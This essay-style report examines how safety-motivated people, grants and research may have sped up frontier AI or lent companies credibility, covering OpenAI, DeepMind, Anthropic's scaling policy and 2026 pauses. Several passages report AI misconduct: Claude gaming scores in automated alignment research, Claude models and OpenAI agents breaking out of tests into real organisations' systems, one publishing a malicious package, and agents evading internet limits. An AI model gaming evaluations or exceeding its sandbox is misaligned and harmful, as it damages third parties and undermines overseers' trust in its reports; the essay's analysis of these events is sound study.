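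These correlations show that more capable models know more about ethics. That is weak evidence of spillover, because it doesn't show that teaching a model ethics makes it more capable. The correlations are much better evidence for the licensing worry, because a company can train a larger model and see its truthfulness and ethics scores rise while the model also learns more about cyberattacks. Companies can also use such scores to improve their reputations, a separate problem that "How safety staff can lend companies credibility" covers.

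The models in the 2024 study are now old. More recently, *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how prone models are to choose harmful actions when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. It found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same votes to measure alignment, which shows how blurred the line between capability and alignment is.

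The audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. On one of those three, R-Judge, answering "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and likewise found that capability tests with the same label mostly agree with one another, while safety tests for refusal or bias often don't agree at all.

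The newer safety tests seem to measure general capability less than the older ones did, but any two of them may measure different things. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore probably find a safety test that the model passes.

### Automated alignment research

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and started again.

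Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 humans had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Claude's figure is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since Claude cost about $4 an hour to run and the humans were paid $150. For all ten alignment failures studied, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that Claude had never seen.

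The study gives little evidence of direct spillover. Its methods made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged capabilities, but the test had so few questions that a drop of up to about 11 points could pass.

However, the research loop could favour capabilities. A company can replace the deception benchmark with a programming benchmark and leave the rest of the system as it is. Progress is fastest where a computer can score each attempt quickly, which is easier for programming than for deception that appears only after days of work. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that companies are already using AI to build its successors,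 and they will probably continue whether or not anyone automates alignment. Using the same tools for alignment should therefore leave it less far behind capability than it would otherwise be.

Licensing dangerous AI is a greater danger than speeding it up, because automated researchers work on failures that already have a benchmark, and those are mostly the ones that are easy to recognize. These researchers can also raise a score without improving the model. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of Claude's 1,601 attempts, and in most of those Claude had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but a developer that trusted such a score would lower its estimate of the risk while the true risk stayed the same.

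### Why some safety work has to start early

In the release example, waiting lowered the system's risk from 15% to 8%. A delay does this only if people use it for safety work, and they make more progress if they can build on earlier research. Suppose that without the early research, the delayed system would have had a 20% risk. Early release at 15% would then be safer, and the research would help however likely the system was to be released anyway.

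The main case for doing safety work before it is urgently needed, even if some of it speeds up AI, is that later safety work depends on it. Christiano argues that researchers can't test their ideas about how RLHF will fail until someone has built it. Some more ambitious methods also use RLHF as a component. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right, so the models must be able to learn from human judgments. Engineers also need several years of practice at turning such ideas into working systems, which they can't get if they start only a few months before the work is urgently needed.

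Dai accepts that solving an illegible problem may require solving legible ones first. He would ask how strong that dependence is, and whether even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. Automation makes these questions more important, because if Claude can find a fix for a well-understood failure in a couple of days, people have less reason to spend years on such failures in advance.

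The automated researchers still need someone to tell them what to fix. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as the first weakness of their approach, because the system has nothing to improve without a benchmark. Discovering such a failure and building a good test for it gives a cautious developer a reason to wait, and gives automated researchers something to work on if the developer is reckless.

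## Safety-motivated people who advanced frontier AI

People who worry about AI have also sped it up more directly, by founding, funding or staffing the companies that build it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had such people among their founders or early backers. A safety researcher's work can make a chatbot more useful as a side effect, but someone who thinks the world needs a careful AI company has to build powerful AI on purpose and keep up with the companies they fear.

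### DeepMind

DeepMind met its first major investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference hosted by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who feared AI and was one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously. Thiel funded the conference, which was held every year. Demis Hassabis met him there and won his backing, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and talked to Thiel about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel met Hassabis and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million.

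The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with a role in the introduction. Legg, inside the company, was also worried about AI, and in 2011 he called it his "number 1 risk for this century". But Hassabis wanted to build AI anyway. He prepared for a year to meet one investor, so he would probably have found another, though it might have taken him longer because few investors in 2010 took human-level AI seriously.

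Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI. He had come across Yudkowsky's writing around 2009 and found it extremely persuasive, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" but thought he had failed. An investor displaces other money only if the company turns someone else away; otherwise he adds to the total. Tallinn has said that he joined only the later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, which can't have given him much say when Google bought it in 2014.

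In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (tweet reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). He also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, DT Next reports.

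Altman knows why he started OpenAI, so his tweet is useful testimony on that point. The rest of it is opinion, and he had a motive to tease Yudkowsky, who had accused AI companies of endangering everyone. Nobody can rank Yudkowsky's influence against that of the engineers who invented the methods behind today's language models.

### OpenAI and the $30 million grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, with Musk and Tallinn among its early backers, according to Fortune (2020). In an email to Musk that May, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Fear of Google thus helped create a competing AI company.

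Two years later Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from what the money paid for. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

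Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It forecast OpenAI's importance well, but it published its long case for the grant without discussing whether the money might speed up AI, even though it noted that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research.

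Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The blogger Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that Open Philanthropy's grant gave OpenAI something more valuable than money, the public support of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was eight times the $3.75 million that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), Yudkowsky's organisation received over three years.

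The money may have mattered too. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the company reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, $30 million was about a fifth of the total.

How much the grant sped up OpenAI depends on what OpenAI would have done without that fifth of its budget. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. With $100 million, the chance of at least one such result would be 63%. Another $30 million would raise it to 73%, a big effect for one grant.

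Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI would have replaced the money. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and with less money it would probably have gone to investors sooner. If so, the grant hardly changed the amount of research OpenAI did, and may even have delayed its shift to a profit-making model. This is plausible because OpenAI had famous backers and well-known researchers, but it is still a guess about a negotiation that never took place.

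The benefits are even harder to check. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed OpenAI's activities in concrete ways, but outsiders can't tell because board discussions are confidential. Karnofsky, who left the board in 2021, said in a 2023 interview that OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place, but he also called its overall effect "highly debatable".

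In November 2023, the board's formal control of OpenAI proved weak in practice. It fired Altman, but most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism who had voted to remove him, lost their seats.

### Scaling, GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei's group at OpenAI did more to advance AI than the grant could have. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text, falls predictably as the model grows. If data and computing power don't run short, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model ten times larger therefore has a loss about 16% lower.

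With this discovery, companies could roughly predict what they would get for their money before spending it. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task.

Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders co-wrote the scaling paper, and five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. They already had experience in safety. Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and had worked with Christiano on learning from human feedback. He has since said that one reason to scale up language models was that the early ones weren't capable enough for that kind of training to work well. Safety was therefore part of the motive for the research itself.

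Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. They wanted a company that put safety first but also had frontier models to study. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX later invested about $500 million. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a leading donor to effective altruist causes.

Anthropic explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude more widely only after ChatGPT had narrowed Claude's lead. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, which is good evidence that the safety motive affected what it did. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot race by about half a year at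 most.

### Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and got much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. People who worry about AI use its forecasts and its data on computing power to help judge how much time they have. In April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to automate all work.

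Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents practise tasks and receive scores, so that developers can train them by trial and error. TechCrunch reported in September 2025, citing two unnamed sources, that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic. Funders who had paid for research on where AI was heading had thus helped train people who later worked to speed up its development.

Mechanize is weaker evidence of acceleration than GPT-3 is. Many companies sell training environments, and AI developers also build their own, so Mechanize's customers would have had other suppliers. Its founders also didn't claim to be building a more careful AI company. They thought that automation would bring enormous benefits and that opponents of rapid progress were mistaken. Funders can't prevent such cases just by checking whether someone knows a lot about AI risk, because a person can understand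 the arguments and reject them.

### How recruits move into capabilities work

**Belief in a careful leader.** The belief that a careful company should lead AI development is the best documented route, because founders and investors have described it themselves. Altman gave a version of the argument in 2015, and Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should care a lot about "winning the race". Anyone who accepts the argument can move from safety to capabilities without feeling that their goals have changed, since improving the careful company's models is part of the plan. But employees of several rival companies can each believe that theirs is the careful one.

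A company can also find a new use for a safety researcher's work while the researcher's job stays the same. OpenAI's alignment researchers trained InstructGPT to follow instructions using human feedback, and in January 2022 the company made it the default model for its business customers. The evidence that managers move safety staff onto product launches is mostly anecdotal, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

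People who work every day with confident, likeable builders of AI may come to share their confidence. The household that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 shows how close some of these people were, but not that any of them changed another's mind. Safety researchers can also influence engineers. A survey of the same people before and after they joined an AI company would help, but nobody seems to have published one.

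**Pay and equity.** The sums are well documented, but their effect on people's judgment isn't. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and they would have lost a lot of money if it had collapsed. They may also have threatened to leave because they liked Altman or thought the board had acted badly. Some people are willing to give up the money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

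Barnett's change of mind seems sincere. He had argued publicly against an indefinite pause in AI development in 2023, well before he co-founded Mechanize, so the company's prospects don't explain his views well. People who move to capabilities work after studying the risks may even be right. But anyone who still thinks faster AI is dangerous should count that work as a harm that resulted from training them, even if they reached their conclusions honestly.

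These cases show that some recruits move from safety to capabilities work, but not how many. Safety researchers who found AI companies are more likely to become well known than those who stay in safety. To estimate the risk for a new recruit, someone would have to follow everyone who entered the field in a given year, record their later jobs, and compare them with similar people who never entered it, because some of those who now work on capabilities would have done so anyway. The section "Choosing AI roles that are unlikely to backfire" compares roles and covers the precautions a recruit can take.

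### Measuring the acceleration

The natural measure of how much safety-motivated people sped up AI is time. If AI reaches some level of ability in March 2030, and would have reached it in September 2030 without them, they sped it up by six months. Investment and publicity matter only as far as they change that date.

By a rough estimate, OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 nearly a year and a half ahead of the trend in model size. The largest comparable models had about 8 billion parameters in August 2019 and 17 billion in February 2020, so their size was doubling about every six months. At that rate, a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, would have appeared around October 2021.

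This figure could be too low because Nvidia and Microsoft, which built the two earlier models, were partly following OpenAI's GPT-2. It could also be too high because a company that started scaling later could have used cheaper chips to catch up quickly (the hardware overhang).

Rival companies' records would be better evidence. If Google had already planned a model of GPT-3's size for late 2020, OpenAI brought models of that size forward by a few months. The effect was larger if Google's managers approved their large models only after reading about GPT-3. Records from investors and cloud companies could similarly show which results persuaded them to spend.

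Without such records, people's guesses vary widely. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AI by one to four weeks. One defender of the 2017 grant guessed that people with safety or longtermist motives had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years through their work at OpenAI, though he said others he talked to gave lower figures. He still thought having these people at OpenAI was probably good on balance, because of their safety work and their influence. Both estimates could be right, since Christiano's covers a single product and the defender's covers years of work by many people.

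### If everyone who was worried had stayed away

Karnofsky guesses that a mass withdrawal would slow AI only slightly, and do harm on balance, because he thinks many AI developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and have no wish to slow down. If Anthropic withdrew, he says, they would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He therefore doesn't see the race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each gains by going ahead. He agrees that racing would be wrong in a true prisoner's dilemma, much as littering is.

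The size of the slowdown depends on how many people would leave. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of capabilities researchers, doubling their number makes progress about 40% faster. On that assumption, if 10% of them left and nobody replaced them, progress that would have taken five years would take about three months longer. If 30% left, it would take almost a year longer, or about five months longer if companies replaced half of them. The most productive researchers contribute disproportionately to progress, and several of those who worked on GPT-3 would have been among the people leaving.

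Karnofsky's argument is also about the present. He says plenty of players now want to win, which was much less true in 2010. Some of today's competition exists because worried people joined earlier. OpenAI was a response to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. His argument may therefore be a good reason for Anthropic not to close today but a poor defence of the decisions that led to Anthropic.

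If people worried about AI risk had never worked on frontier AI, it would still have advanced. Academic researchers showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and in 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 and its successors use. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all building larger language models before GPT-3. But Google was slow to release its chatbots, and without OpenAI it would have had less reason to hurry. A delay of many months seems more likely than one of a few days, although much of it might have disappeared as other companies caught up.

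If careful people withdraw from AI development, the resulting delay is good only if it outweighs their loss. Suppose their absence adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe because the remaining developers take more chances, and each year of delay subtracts two. Withdrawal then reduces the risk only if it delays AI by more than a year and a half. If their absence added only half a point, a delay of more than three months would be enough. The case for taking part therefore depends partly on how little these people speed up AI, but mostly on how much safer they make it.

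Karnofsky hopes that a frontier company can make AI safer in several ways. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract staff by being responsible, which pushes other companies to become more responsible too. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave in use and in tests. A few years ago, he wasn't sure that a company could do all this and still compete, and he warns that Anthropic's success at both "may not last".

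Critics also reply that worried people all reason alike. Each founder, investor and engineer decides that someone less careful will do the work if they don't, and together they build an industry that none of them wanted. Tallinn has conceded that this is a fair criticism of his own investments. Karnofsky responds by considering what would happen if the whole group left at once, which is the right question. The critics' argument then holds only if the group is large enough for its departure to matter, and nobody has counted how many people are in it.

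### Anthropic as a leading developer

Anthropic no longer follows behind the frontier. In late September 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first and second, with scores of 58 and 56, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. A company in that position can't plausibly claim that it only keeps up with others, even though Anthropic doesn't lead on every test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July.

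Anthropic's models are also beginning to do AI research. Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026), reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The number is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If it is even roughly right, past work on capabilities is helping to speed up the next round, and resigning does less to slow that work because the models can do part of the departing staff's jobs.

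Anthropic's precautions have not always prevented harm. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the company had set up the tests wrongly. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The tests were capability evaluations, so the harm came from safety work as well as from the models' abilities.

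The breaches weaken the claim that a careful company can run such models safely, but they don't show that less careful companies would do better. Anthropic made the breaches public, which fits Karnofsky's hope that a frontier company will inform the world. The section "How safety staff can lend companies credibility" covers how far Anthropic is bound by its written safety policy, which it loosened in 2026.

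Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gives it far more money for both safety research and larger models. It also gives outside shareholders a stake in the company's growth. Employees can sell their equity more easily, so they can afford to leave if they were there only for the money, or to object if they worry about the risks. But the company would now lose far more by pausing than it gave up in 2022, when it chose not to release Claude.

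## How safety staff can lend companies credibility

AI companies depend on the trust of engineers choosing where to work, customers choosing whose models to buy, and legislators deciding how strictly to regulate. Few of these people can judge the danger themselves, so they rely on visible signs, such as respected safety researchers on staff, a published safety policy or outside testing of the company's models. All of these can reduce the risk, but if they reassure people more than the reduction justifies, a dangerous company can find it easier to hire, sell and avoid regulation.

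In *safety-washing*, managers deliberately mislead people by advertising safety work they know to be inadequate, much as an oil company might advertise its wind farms. But people can also get a false sense of security without anyone lying to them. For example, a researcher and her company might truthfully report that her filter blocks most attacks, and a legislator might wrongly conclude that the company has the danger under control. She can correct an honest misunderstanding by explaining what the filter misses, but if her managers want people to be misled, she may have to resign or go public.

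Outsiders often can't tell which of the two they are seeing. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Whether or not Anthropic believed what it wrote, a company known for its safety research was better placed to reassure Congress than one without that reputation.

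### Remmelt Ellen's case against safety jobs at AI companies

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), the AI critic Remmelt Ellen argued that safety researchers should not work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. He gave four reasons: capability spillovers, the pressure that companies put on their staff, and two that together concern credibility.

Ellen thinks safety researchers can't keep up with companies that keep making their models larger and connecting them to more of the world. Engineers make a medical device or an aeroplane safe by first limiting what it is for and where people will use it. AI companies want to sell one system to everyone for everything, so he thinks nobody can test it properly. He concludes that researchers at these companies add almost nothing to actual safety but a good deal to perceived safety. People who think a company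 is safe are less willing to impose the restrictions that Ellen thinks would work.

The philosopher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research that can't keep up is merely useless, and that it does net harm only if the reassurance it gives outweighs whatever it achieves. He agreed that Ellen's conclusion would follow in that case, but he doubted that the reassurance does outweigh the achievements. He said that methods of controlling AI only have to work long enough for people to get important work out of AI systems. He also doubted that investors and regulators notice whether a company's safety team is any good.

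This last doubt matters for someone choosing a job. Suppose a new law would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, but a company's team of 100 safety researchers makes legislators complacent, which reduces the law's chance of passing from 30% to 25%. The team's reputation then adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk. If its research removes only 0.4 points, the team does net harm.

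One more researcher might still do good. If she contributes as much research as the average member, she lowers the risk by 0.004 percentage points. She does net harm only if her arrival lowers the chance of the law by more than 0.04 points. An average member's share of the team's effect on the law is slightly larger, at 0.05 points. But legislators can hardly tell a team of 101 from a team of 100, so her effect is probably much smaller. A famous scientist whose name appears in the company's press releases could have a much larger effect.

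Ellen responds by considering the whole community of people worried about AI. He argued in a comment on the LessWrong copy of his post that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, many people would see that the companies needed restricting. One commenter there replied with the replaceability argument, adding that the safety-washing would continue "just marginally less effectively". Both could be right, since a movement's boycott would make the news even though one person's would go unnoticed. Ellen's argument is therefore more convincing as advice to 80,000 Hours than to an individual applicant.

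Ellen had been in contact with 80,000 Hours since 2023, when he complained privately that its job board called posts at OpenAI and Anthropic "handpicked" and didn't warn applicants about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours removed one of the posts he had flagged. When he went public, Benjamin Hilton replied for the organisation that it didn't think safety research at these companies was net harmful, and that even a non-safety job there could be the best step for some readers. His colleague Conor Barnes said links to the organisation's article on the subject had accidentally disappeared from the job board. 80,000 Hours restored them and took down an advertisement for a prompt engineer.

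The article behind Hilton's reply has since become more cautious. Its August 2024 update recommends avoiding most jobs at frontier companies, including sales, communications and fundraising, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about its influence. 80,000 Hours still thinks safety staff can reduce risk at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. But it argues against these jobs mostly on the grounds that they speed up AI, so it largely leaves Ellen's point about reassurance unanswered.

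### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The promise impressed people because computing power is expensive, and giving up a fifth of it would show that the company was serious about safety.

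Outsiders couldn't see whether OpenAI delivered. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got anything close to 20%, and that nobody had told it whether to expect 5% a year or most of it in the fourth year. Fortune also reported, according to Quartz, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

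OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months. If it had spread the promised 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4% by then, so a figure far below 20% doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its word. The rejected requests are stronger evidence that it did. All these accounts come from unnamed sources, and they don't show whether OpenAI's leaders meant to mislead anyone or made a sincere promise and then found more profitable uses for the chips. Either way, recruits and the public believed for most of a year that the safety effort was larger than it was.

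Outsiders learned the truth about OpenAI because safety staff left. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike followed within days and wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", Fortune reported. Three months earlier, Ellen had said that if insiders exposed bad practices, he would have some hope that safety jobs did good after all. Both Leike and Fortune's sources came close to this, and people listened to them because they had worked at OpenAI.

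But OpenAI had made such criticism expensive, as Kokotajlo found when he refused to promise not to criticize the company. 80,000 Hours notes that until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements with departing employees even forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. A company with such agreements gains credibility when it hires a respected researcher and loses little if she leaves in disgust. Anthropic now promises in writing not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns.

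OpenAI moved the remaining superalignment researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes wrote that integrating them might have merit, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI later broke up another group, the seven-person "mission alignment" team created in September 2024.

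### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out dangerous abilities that a model might develop and the protections each would require. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the protections in place in time.

80,000 Hours thinks the policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and report that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is evidence against Ellen's claim that safety work inside companies mainly helps them escape restriction, because here legislators used a voluntary policy as a starting point for binding rules.

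On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives much the same reason as Karnofsky does for not withdrawing from AI development, which is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It has made no promise to stop if it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when people would most want one.

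The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because from the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach the same abilities. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, but they write that it failed to correct the impression, which many people had, that the pledge was binding. This looks more like a false sense of security than safety-washing, because the footnote was public, though Anthropic still benefited from the misunderstanding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises, and recruits who joined because of the pledge have the strongest reason to want an answer.

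Holden Karnofsky, a safety-motivated employee, led the rewrite that loosened Anthropic's policy, partly because the old version rewarded the company for not noticing danger. If evaluators declared that a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have to add expensive protections or pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out this ability with confidence. The new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress.

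In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It seems to be doing this so far. It released a *Risk Report* in August 2026 and said in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters almost three months early. But Anthropic chooses the goals and judges its own progress, and must get an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund came to accept the new policy because they would rather a company be honest about what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

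### Who or what made companies hold back in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026, which could mean that safety staff restrain their employers as well as lend them credibility. That depends on why each company slowed down.

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in late September, both times after incidents involving its agents. In July, its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The late September pause covered its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked that decision to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while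 the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases of agents probing US government websites.

Anthropic's summer pause also followed incidents. The company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that, after disclosing the break-ins by Claude models, it halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Safety staff may have decided what to stop and for how long, but they had the opportunity because of the break-ins.

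OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October is better evidence of insiders' influence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI's own testers found the problem before the public had the model. But OpenAI had just had two embarrassing months, and the same result might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

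At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had raised the standard it must meet before training (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, many of them from teams that train models. Safety-minded people probably caused this delay, though most of them may be executives.

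Reassigning 100 engineers is hard to fake, and leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real setback. The delay still improves Anthropic's reputation soon after its stock-market listing, and the public has only Amodei's word for the reasons. His denial is also narrow, since the summer's break-ins may have changed what Anthropic considered an acceptable standard. The company's written policy may also have contributed to the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news brief, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before the listing. Neither account connects that step to the delay.

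Lower-ranking employees have also tried to slow the companies. In July 2026, AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The similar titles suggest that the employees' message reached executives. But the Hugging Face attack also happened in July, so we can't tell from the timing whether the letter or the attack did more to change executives' minds.

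Embedded evaluators could reduce false assurance, because they would see what a company does as well as what it publishes. Amodei wants a law to give them the same kind of access as employees. But if evaluators depend on the company's goodwill, they could become another source of undeserved trust. An evaluator who needed the company's permission to criticise it, for example, would improve its reputation without informing the public. Anthropic's rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are a useful standard. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they are free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential details.

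## How governance and advocacy can make AI riskier

A law can force every company in a country to take precautions, which no company's safety team can do. Karnofsky thinks the risk from AI can't become really low without government policy. But a mistaken law also binds every company, and campaigners can't control how governments and voters react to their warnings.

### Warnings that start a race

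Campaigners trying to persuade a government that AI is dangerous usually have to explain how powerful it could become. Officials may conclude that they need to get it before their rivals do. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme that built the first bombs, while Germany never came close. But physicists had already published the discovery of nuclear fission, so governments would probably have seen the possibility without the letter.

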